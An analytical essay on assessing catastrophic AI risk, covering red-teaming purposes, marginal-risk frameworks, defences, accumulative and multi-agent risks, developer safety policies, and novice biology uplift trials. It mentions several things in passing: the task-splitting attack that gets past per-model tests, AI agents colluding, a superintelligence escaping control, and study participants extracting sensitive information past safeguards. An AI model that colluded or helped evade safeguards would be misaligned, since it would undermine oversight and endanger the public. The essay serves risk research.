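Narayanan and Kapoor would keep testing but change its purpose. They write that red teams need not test whether someone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. Red teams should instead find out what attackers will soon be able to do, so that defenders get early warning. For example, they could build software that runs a whole cyberattack, from the first search for victims to the removal of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor want third parties to lead this work because they doubt that developers would do it well. A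 company that built the best possible hacking system from its own model would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a tool for hackers, so it might prefer not to find out what the model can do. OpenAI publicly classified Astra as Critical, which is some evidence against their prediction about developers, although OpenAI could combine that admission with limits on who may use the strongest abilities.

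The essay also explains why people go on treating safety as a property of models: "Because it would be convenient for everyone if it were true!" Companies could establish whether a model was safe enough to release, and researchers could work on safety with the technical methods they already have. Liability would also be simple, because a company would pay only if its guarantee failed. This convenience may well explain part of the habit, but it doesn't weaken the reasons for testing models first.

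### Accidents in whole systems

Safety engineers reached a similar conclusion about accidents long before language models existed. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and managers, and gives the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander as an example. Unfolding the legs during the descent probably produced a false signal that the craft had landed. The software then switched off the engines, and the craft crashed. The legs and the software each worked as specified, so an engineer who tested them separately could have passed both.

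A capability evaluation is like a test of one component of a system. Suppose a model gives the right drug dose 99 times in 100. That might be acceptable in a hospital where a pharmacist checks every prescription, but the same model with the same score would sooner or later poison someone in an automatic dispenser with no check.

The comparison with engineering is imperfect, because an aircraft maker knows which engines, crews and routes it has to consider, while the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know most of the settings in which people will use it. The developer can't analyse those settings one by one before release, which is partly why it tests capabilities instead. Hospitals, airlines and power companies know their own settings, so they should probably carry out a share of the assessment. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* that aviation already works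 this way. Its regulators held AI to the industry's existing safety standards and did not lower them to speed up its use.

### What an open model adds

Assessors also consider defences when they work out marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes a six-step method for doing this with open models. The right-hand column applies the steps to one threat, in which criminals use an open model to find flaws in software. Its details about existing tools come from *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

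| Step | What the assessor does | Finding software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Specifies who would do what, and to whom | Criminals search widely used programs for unknown flaws |
| 2. Existing risk | Establishes what those people can already do without open models | Free tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails, have for years found flaws on a scale no human can match |
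| 3. Existing defences | Establishes what already stops them | Software makers run the same tools, with better access to their own systems |
| 4. Marginal risk | Looks for evidence that the open model adds to the harm, after allowing for steps 2 and 3 | Compares attackers who have the model with attackers who have only the older tools |
| 5. New defences | Judges how easily defenders could deal with the added risk | Software makers can use the model to find and repair flaws first |
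| 6. Uncertainty | States the assumptions and what could overturn them | A stronger model might help attackers more than defenders |

Narayanan and Kapoor report that when Kapoor and his co-authors applied the framework in 2024, they found that the marginal risk from open models was low for automated flaw-finding but substantial for intimate images made without consent. A single verdict on open models would therefore have been wrong for at least one of these harms.

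The framework is more demanding than the marginal-risk review in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which concentrates on what other developers have released. Steps 3 and 5 also require the assessor to study defenders. But the framework's results go out of date. The low figure for cyber security came more than two years before OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, so anyone relying on that figure now would need to repeat steps 2 to 5 with current models.

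### Changing a capability or adapting to it

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give a more general account of where people can act. They describe a chain in which a capability is developed, spreads to many users and is used harmfully, causing an initial harm and then a wider impact. A company acts on the first two links when it withholds an ability, filters requests or limits access, which they call modifying the capability. Adaptation is everything society does about the later links, "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse". They compare modifying capabilities to cutting carbon emissions, and adaptation to building flood defences.

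Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write phishing messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer, steals confidential documents and sells them to a foreign state. Society can avoid the harmful use, defend against the initial harm or remedy its consequences:

- To avoid the use, the manufacturer makes it hard for outsiders to find the names and contact details of its staff.
- To defend against the theft, it trains staff to recognise phishing, and lets only a few people open the most sensitive files, each with a colleague's approval.
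- To remedy a theft that succeeds, it will have placed false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer cannot trust what it has bought. The government can also discourage staff with relevant practical knowledge from working for the foreign state.

Bernardi and colleagues expect action on capabilities alone to become less effective as models become cheaper to build. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By the time of their paper, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 needed. A government that tried to control every model above a fixed level of ability would have to supervise ever smaller organisations and perhaps eventually individuals. Some developers will also release models without safeguards, and thieves may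 steal the weights of other models.

They define resilience as a society's capacity to adapt, which is narrower than the ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm. A resilient society in their sense repeatedly identifies risks, chooses responses, puts them in place and measures whether they work. They do not assume that societies will manage this. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its consequences had become common knowledge, and AI changes faster than cigarettes did.

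In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor centre their policy on resilience. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning limits on how many people can obtain powerful AI, because it leaves society exposed if the limits fail even once. Some of their proposals would help however AI develops, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and support for defenders who adopt AI. They concede that others, including open releases, could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and recommend pursuing those cautiously.

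Their proposals for research matter most for risk assessment. They find "a striking dearth of knowledge" about how malicious actors use AI, and note that the main database of AI incidents relies on news reports. An assessor who does not know how attackers use models has to guess at the threat model, however good the capability test is.

Kapoor and Narayanan's own theory also raises a difficulty for their case. They argue that organisations adopt AI slowly because they have to build products, change routines and satisfy regulators. In the 2026 essay, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, they acknowledge that an attacker needs to do none of this before causing harm. But by the same theory, hospitals, schools and electricity companies should adopt new defences slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the change will not be smooth by default, and recall that 15-year-olds brought down leading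 shopping sites and search engines in the internet's early years before defenders caught up. Society can recover from attacks like these, but a similar delay in defending against epidemics could kill thousands of people. How quickly cyber defenders have adapted to AI is an empirical question.

### The risk calculation with defences

The invented example of ten rare attackers can show how much defences could matter. In it, the model raised each attacker's yearly chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. Suppose those figures already allow for defences that stop half of all workable attacks. Each attacker's yearly chance of mounting a workable attack is then 0.2% without the model and 2% with it.

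If *n* is the number of attackers, *p* the chance that each mounts a workable attack and *s* the share of workable attacks that defences stop, the yearly chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *s*))ⁿ

| Share of workable attacks stopped | Yearly risk without the model | Yearly risk with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 80% | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

If the share of attacks stopped rises from 50% to 95%, the share that gets through falls from 50% to 5%, which cancels the attackers' tenfold gain. The yearly risk returns to about 1%, its level before the model existed. A capability test would give the same result in all three rows, so an assessor could not use it to determine which row the world is in.

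However, the model still multiplies the risk by nearly ten in every row. With the better defences and no model, the risk would have been 0.1%. A return to 1% may satisfy an assessor who cares about absolute risk, but for one who cares about marginal risk, the model has cancelled the whole benefit of the better defences. The effort required also grows with each success. Defenders who already stop 95% of attacks would have to stop 99.5% to cancel another tenfold gain.

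Above all, the example assumes that defences work as well against rare, skilled attackers as against everyone else. Suppose they stop 95% of the attacks by eight of the ten people, but only half of those by the two most skilled. The yearly risk is then about 2.8%, nearly three times the figure in the table. Skilled attackers can also look for hospitals or software that nobody has protected. A defence that catches 95% of ordinary phishing may catch far less of what a determined group sends. Assessors who measured defences only against everyday crime could therefore miss this weakness, much as they could miss terrorists by looking in a random sample of users.

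So defences need worst-case testing too. Kapoor and Narayanan propose something close to this for biology, where trusted experts would try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find gaps in how orders are screened and materials are tracked.

The example also holds the number of attackers at ten. If the model encouraged ninety more people to try, with the same chance of success, the yearly risk at 95% would be back up to 9.5%. The example also assumes the defences are working before the attackers have the model. If the defences arrive two years late, the risk stays near 10% in each of those years.

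None of these figures is an estimate. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe lack a sound basis, because there are no sets of similar past events or precise models to derive them from. They would rather assessors tracked the balance between attackers and defenders in each domain. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that one system can favour attackers in one domain and defenders in another, so no single value of *s* could describe a general-purpose model.

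### Finding the best point of intervention

Cullen O'Keefe, director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in a personal newsletter post of 2 May 2024, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thinks they make several important points and some incorrect ones. He argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the setting in which people use it, and that finding the best place for each takes skill. He writes that blanket statements ruling out one level "are not helpful".

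In the 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for images of child abuse and memorised text, which give O'Keefe some support. They also refer to the legal principle of the least-cost avoider, under which responsibility falls on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Similarly, *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), from O'Keefe's own Institute for Law & AI, advises policymakers to identify the harm precisely and then the actor best placed to prevent it, who will sometimes be the developer.

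Better evidence for O'Keefe has appeared since the exchange. The University of Oxford describes a study whose researchers used keyword lists and a classifier to remove dangerous material from the data before training any model on it. They discarded about 8–9% of the data and kept the model's general knowledge. The filtered model resisted more than 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of further training on the removed subject. It hardly matters that the model lacks context, because a model that never learned the material cannot recall it for anyone, whatever the user claims. However, a user can still supply the missing information, for instance through a search tool. Filtering also works best for narrow bodies of knowledge. Hacking would probably be much harder to filter out, because so much of it is ordinary programming.

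A developer can also add safeguards outside the model. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) starts from the same observation as Narayanan and Kapoor, that a model lacks the real-world context of a request and so refuses some legitimate users and helps some harmful ones. It proposes giving sensitive outputs only to users whose identity the provider has verified. The provider supplies the missing context once, when it verifies the user, and does not have to give the model anyone's search history. OpenAI's Daybreak and Rosalind programmes for vetted specialists work similarly.

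Access controls and monitoring work only while the developer hosts the model. Educated Guesswork's *AI Security Policy* argues that guardrails on hosted models are modestly effective, but that sophisticated users can switch to open models, so policy has to concentrate on the effects of misuse. Safeguards also vary in quality between companies, and an attacker can pick the weakest. These are strong reasons for downstream defences, but a developer's own safeguards can still matter. If one company's model can do something no open model can, its safeguards may be the only obstacle to misuse until open models catch up.

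O'Keefe's position therefore seems the better guide for catastrophic harms, while Narayanan and Kapoor's seems better for phishing and most everyday misuse. Nobody can make a model that writes only honest emails, but filters catch many of the dishonest ones at little cost. For an engineered pathogen, it makes sense to filter the training data, restrict access and screen orders for materials together, because any one of these could fail and a single failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

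Two weeks later O'Keefe published a post, *Widespread access to defense-dominant technologies can still increase risk*. The calculation shows one way this could happen. A model might help a thousand hospitals a great deal and ten attackers only a little, and so favour defence overall. If one of the ten then succeeds at something irreversible, the benefits elsewhere do not make up for it.

### Whether defences excuse weak safeguards

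Once an assessment gives credit for society's defences, a developer could use them as an excuse to release a hazardous model, saying that hospitals, banks and police forces will cope. OpenAI's reasons for no longer tracking persuasion already come close to this. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes a related argument, in which people cite a supposed arms race with China to justify abandoning long-established methods for setting acceptable risk.

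Critics can cite Kapoor and Narayanan's own writing here. In 2026 they listed it as an advantage that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies". Somebody still has to bear the burden, and in their 2024 essay they wrote that downstream defences place a great one on the rest of society. Everyone has to learn, for example, that a realistic video no longer proves anything. They thought developers had a moral duty to bear some of that burden, but that the law had no means of making them.

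The defences may also not exist. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post, expects many deaths from publishing the weights of models that can help people make bioweapons. It accepts that much better screening of DNA orders could reduce the danger, but says "we don't have these biodefense measures in place".

Part of the answer is that Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptation as a complement to safeguards, not a replacement, and recommend that companies release frontier systems in stages so that society has time to adapt. A stronger answer is to hold defences to the same standard of evidence as safeguards. A developer that counts on defences stopping 95% of attacks would have to show that they do so on the date of release, against the attacker in its own threat model. Planned defences would not count. This rule could easily make a wider assessment stricter than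 one of the model alone. If hospitals needed a year to patch a kind of flaw that a new model can find, the developer would have reason to delay a release that its capability tests alone would have allowed.

Relying on safeguards alone makes it tempting to neglect defences. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that adversaries, especially states, can match the most capable models within months. If the main protection is keeping such models from adversaries, one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could undo it, and the damage would be greater where nobody had invested in other defences.

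The proposed standard does make developers depend on institutions they do not control. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan rated the world's readiness for catastrophic AI risk as "We have work to do but we're on track". In the 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan are less positive about the United States. They call its policy on resilience so far underwhelming, and blame a federal government that struggles to pass laws, allocate money and coordinate its own agencies. Until that changes, an American developer will seldom be able to show that public defences are strong enough to count much in its model's favour.

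## Risks that build up across many models and developers

Some catastrophes might happen without any single model being dangerous. Capability tests and studies of one model's users could then find nothing alarming while the danger grew. Researchers who worry about this have less evidence than either side of the dispute over testing. But companies already face a practical version of the problem, because several release models at about the same time and each release can add a little to the total risk.

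### Three chains with no dangerous model

Anthropic's first safety policy (2023) defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have happened without it. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh found two gaps in this definition in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024). First, several models that are each below the danger threshold might exceed it together. An attacker could give the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a job to a strong model, and the easy but plainly harmful parts to a weak model that refuses nothing. Each model would pass its own test, the strong one because it refuses harmful requests and the weak one because it lacks dangerous abilities. Second, the definition leaves out indirect causes. If new AI models set off an arms race between states that ended in war, no model would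 have directly caused the deaths.

Anthropic has since removed the wording about direct causation, but its current thresholds still describe what particular AI systems can do or how people rely on them.

Kasirzadeh develops the idea in another paper, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which defines an existential risk as a threat of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A decisive risk comes from a single catastrophic event, such as a superintelligent system escaping control and overpowering humanity. An accumulative risk comes from smaller harms that weaken society until it can no longer survive a shock it would once have withstood. For example, fabricated news might make people distrust officials. Job losses and surveillance then add to that distrust, while frequent cyberattacks drain the budgets of hospitals and power companies. When a large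 attack finally cuts the electricity, few people follow the government's instructions and there is no money for repairs. The model used in that attack might be no more capable than one that did little harm ten years earlier.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a chain that needs no attacker and no disobedient machine. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people, as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, that reason weakens:

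1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and companies that refuse lose business to those that don't.
2. Wages shrink as a share of income, so businesses have less reason to make what ordinary households want.
3. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers, and need fewer human officials and soldiers. They can then afford to ignore their citizens more often.
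4. The people and organisations that profit use their money to influence politics and culture in favour of further automation.
5. Voters who want to reverse the change find that they no longer have the economic or political power to do so.

Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since their governments often depend less on taxpayers. This chain could occur even if every model in it were honest and obedient, as long as each did its job well.

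*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when many AI agents, systems that act on their own to pursue a goal, interact. It distinguishes three kinds of failure: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may fight, and agents that should compete may collude. In a typical chain of events, agents react alike to the same signal, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data. Each reaction becomes a new signal for the other agents, and the process moves too fast for people to step in. An evaluator who tested one agent alone would see a sensible response to the first signal.

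Simpler software has already produced failures like these. On 6 May 2010, a large automated sell order in a volatile US stock market set off rapid trading between computer programs, and share prices plunged before recovering most of their losses within about half an hour. German petrol stations provide an example of collusion. Economists found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only after both had adopted pricing software.

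### Whether anyone can test the chains

Long causal stories can seem more likely than they are. Suppose a chain has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before. The whole chain then has about a 17% chance of happening, or 3% if the chance at each step is 50%. Nobody knows the real probabilities for gradual disempowerment, and nobody can run an experiment on a country's decline over thirty years. Kasirzadeh concedes much of this. She suggests simulating how models interact and building tools to trace complex causal chains, but warns that simulations might not carry over to the real world and that predicting long-term indirect effects is enormously complex.

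Another objection is that slow harms give people time to respond. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and in the 2010 crash an automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. OpenAI uses similar reasoning for its rule of tracking only harms that are immediate or cannot be remedied.

One answer is that the usual threat models are also untested chains of events. Nobody has watched a novice with a chatbot obtain a pathogen, grow it, release it and start an epidemic, yet developers set thresholds based on that scenario because they can test some of its steps. Some steps in the slower chains can also be measured. Statisticians can track the share of national income that goes to wages, or the share of tax revenue that comes from workers, and Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to follow indicators of this kind. Researchers can also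 put hundreds of agents into a simulated market and look for collusion.

The argument that slow-building risks leave time to respond is harder to answer in general, but it does not work well for gradual disempowerment, because people lose the ability to respond as the risk grows. They would have to notice the problem and act while they still had influence, and early on most of them might be enjoying cheaper goods.

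These objections seem to me strong enough to rule out giving either slow chain a precise probability, and probably also to rule out halting development at a set level of disempowerment. OpenAI's criteria would exclude gradual disempowerment for much the same reason. It might count as irremediable, but no test of a single model would closely track it. The objections are weaker against watching for early signs, which takes few resources and would be useful even if the full chain never happened. Of the three risks, multi-agent failures have the best evidence because small versions have already occurred.

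### What the companies allow themselves

Anthropic says in its 2026 policy that the overall catastrophic risk depends on many developers. If one paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone.

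For models that reach its threshold for novel biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones and extend them to more uses. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which developers should be able to make a strong case that even well-funded attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with such weapons by using the product or stealing the model's weights.

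Both Anthropic and OpenAI have rules for arguments about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists.

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When the rule applies | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that a rival developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high, and justifies going ahead partly by the risk that other systems pose anyway |
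| What the company may do | Adjust the safeguards it requires in that area | Continue development or release |
| Limit on the risk | The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's | No fixed limit, but Anthropic must explain why the benefits justify the risks |
| What it must disclose | The adjustment, and information supporting its claim to be more protective than the rival | How its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how this affected its judgement, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation |
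| Who approves | Company leadership, as for other safeguard decisions | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, if the argument plays a major role |

As written, OpenAI's policy sets the firmer limit, while Anthropic's requires the more demanding procedure. Anthropic must also report the absolute risk that remains from each threat, so it cannot describe a dangerous model only by comparison with a rival's. OpenAI is rewriting its framework, and its clause may change.

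Anthropic also makes promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a model that meets its threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will keep to this only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have good safety measures, it will match or exceed those measures, and delay until it does. If one competitor finds a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, though not necessarily by delaying.

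This reverses the company's older approach. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund of the think tank GovAI, explains that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version allowed it when a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Under both, Anthropic started from a high standard and could lower it if others were careless. It now starts from a lower standard and promises to raise it if others are careful or if it is clearly ahead. OpenAI's clause still follows the older approach.

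All these rules depend on knowing what competitors are doing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. OpenAI complained on 30 November 2026 that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

### Twelve small increases

A limit on how much risk each release may add does not limit the total risk. Suppose the yearly risk of an AI-assisted catastrophe starts at 1%, and twelve releases by various developers each raise it by a tenth of its current level. After all twelve, the yearly risk is 1% × 1.1¹², or about 3.1%.

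| Release | Added by this release (percentage points) | Yearly risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1.00% |
| 1st | 0.10 | 1.10% |
| 4th | 0.13 | 1.46% |
| 8th | 0.19 | 2.14% |
| 12th | 0.29 | 3.14% |

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe starts at 1% a year, and twelve developers in turn each raise the existing risk by a tenth. Each can truthfully report that it raised the risk by only a tenth, yet the total has more than tripled, to 3.14% a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade has risen from just under 10% to about 27%.

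Each developer measures its model against a world that already contains all the earlier releases, so past increases in risk become part of the baseline. OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not "meaningfully" increase overall risk would not necessarily prevent this. If the company regarded any increase under 15% as not meaningful, all twelve releases would pass. A 2% ceiling on total risk would stop the eighth release, as would a rule that no release may raise the risk to more than double its starting level.

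The example assumes that every release adds risk. A model that duplicates one already available may add almost none, and twelve duplicates would leave the total near 1%. So the calculation doesn't show that the actual total is rising, but it does show that a series of small marginal increases is no evidence that the total is low. Wallace and colleagues gave a similar warning about successive open-weight models.

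### Whether one developer's restraint helps

A developer still has to consider what would change if it held back, and it can use marginal reasoning to work that out. If one of the twelve developers stays out and nobody takes its place, the yearly risk ends at 2.9% instead of 3.1%. If the people who would have misused its model simply use another, the risk stays at 3.1%. The risk could even reach 3.4% if the developer that stays out is careful and a careless one takes its place, with a model that raises the risk by a fifth instead of a tenth. If all twelve hold back, the risk stays at 1%, but no single developer can bring that about.

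Williams and Freund accept that this collective problem is real. They prefer Anthropic's open admission to a promise to pause that the company would probably not keep, partly because an escape clause would tempt it to argue that its marginal contribution was small even when it wasn't. But they add that if only rules for everyone can solve the problem, Anthropic should press harder for regulation, and they thought it was doing less than its own argument implied.

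The defence is weakest when a developer is first to reach an ability. No rival model offers the same help yet, so holding the model back keeps that help from attackers for a while. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead fits this case, but it may rarely apply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay of 30 November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (extract in a post by StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

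Anthropic has held back without such a lead. According to Amodei, it delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Axios).

In the twelve-release example, delaying the last release by six weeks lowers that year's risk by only about 0.03 percentage points. If the company used those six weeks to halve the danger the model adds, the yearly risk would be about 0.14 points lower for as long as people used the model. The work done during a delay may matter much more than the delay. Outsiders would need evidence about Anthropic's improved security to know whether the company had done this work.

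Amodei hopes that responsible conduct also spreads, because other companies copy practices that attract staff and customers. thezvi grants that this sometimes works, but objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by staying at the frontier to set the example, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If that is right, part of the risk that Anthropic attributes to its rivals is a response to Anthropic, and an estimate of its marginal risk that takes the rivals' behaviour as given will be too low.

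## How much AI helps novices with dangerous biology

Any estimate of marginal risk depends on how much a model helps the person using it. Biology is the field where researchers have tried hardest to measure this in people. Most of them have studied novices, partly because the first biological thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic concern people with basic scientific training. On computer-based tasks, novices with AI did several times better than novices without it. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, 4 of 77 novices with AI finished the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without it.

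### Questions and written plans

Models working alone do very well on written biology tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports later scores on the same test, a set of 322 questions from SecureBio. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, and the latest models score between 55% and 61%.

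These scores describe the model, but the thresholds concern what a person can do with it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared novices using AI with novices using only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between the two conditions from one task to the next. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, mostly did one longer computing task each, either with AI or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

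Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

The ratio is large partly because accuracy without AI was so low. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post whose author worked through the paper with AI assistance, puts accuracy at 5% without AI and 17% with it, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. 17 divided by 5 is only 3.4, so the headline figure presumably comes from a statistical model. Participants also knew whether they were in the AI group, and a few found some of the questions posted online in full, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on one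 problem set early.

Two other bodies found gains on written work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that people with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures. If, for example, 20% of people could write such a protocol without AI, about 54% could with it, which is 2.7 times as many. In Anthropic's 2025 trials, participants' written plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as with the internet alone, and doctoral-level biologists' plans for reconstructing a virus scored 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5. Zhang and colleagues note that the Opus 4 result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put that model under stricter safeguards, and that earlier trials of this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

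### The trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the laboratory trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to AI and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. Participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

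The participants used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of these (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus) formed the core sequence. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task but no instructions, and participants worked alone. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

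The AI group could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology switched off. Refusals therefore could not have caused a poor result, which matters when comparing the results with capability tests. The researchers blocked the other group from using AI tools, including the AI summaries on search pages, so its resources were fairly close to the tools of 2021, the baseline OpenAI uses for its High threshold.

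| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval or P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Core sequence, later Bayesian estimate | – | – | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
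| A typical task of this kind, later Bayesian estimate | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Before the trial began, the researchers registered the core sequence as their main measure, and AI made no detectable difference to it. The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. A P value of 0.059 means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce an advantage at least this large about 6% of the time.

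Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model, which starts from a rough expectation and updates it with the data. The model pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. The researchers estimated a probability of about 85% that AI helps at all with a typical task, and found that a roughly 1.4-fold improvement was most likely. Pooling makes better use of scarce data, but they chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered result.

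AI users also got further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of people with AI than without it reached the step. AI seems to have helped people start and make progress more than it helped them finish.

### What the interval rules out

The interval for the ratio on the core sequence, 0.24 to 2.62, is very wide. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the trial's results are compatible with AI cutting it to about 1.6% or raising it to about 17%.

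The trial had so little power because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a survey of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant result if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if it tripled them.

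The trial, often cited as proof that the forecasters were wrong, shows that they were badly wrong about how many novices would finish, but not that they were wrong about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances. They predicted a rise from 12% to 27%, a ratio of 2.25, which lies inside the trial's interval.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers who find "no significant difference" should go on to an equivalence test, choosing in advance the smallest uplift that would be worrying and then checking whether the data exclude it. Their example is a fivefold uplift. The trial is quite reassuring by that standard, since its whole interval is well below 5, but it would not be reassuring against a twofold limit, since the interval includes 2. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* is similarly modest, saying the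 result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

The trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 probably did not make an ordinary novice five times as likely to finish this work in eight weeks. It does not rule out that they gave some help, or that later models do. A 1.4-fold or even twofold uplift is compatible with the data, and would matter if a single success could cause an epidemic. But the trial is not evidence that AI gives novices dangerous abilities, because the AI group did slightly worse on the main measure.

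Using the fivefold figure also assumes that a ratio is the right measure. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that if nobody can do a task without AI and some people can with it, the ratio is infinite, and they treat that as a warning sign that calls for the highest scrutiny. In Active Site's trial, five people finished without any AI, so the ability was rare without the models but not absent.

### Why good answers did not become finished experiments

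One explanation is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to write down. A correct instruction earns marks on a written test, but someone in a laboratory has to carry it out, notice when something looks wrong and work out why. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because videos can demonstrate techniques that are hard to convey in text.

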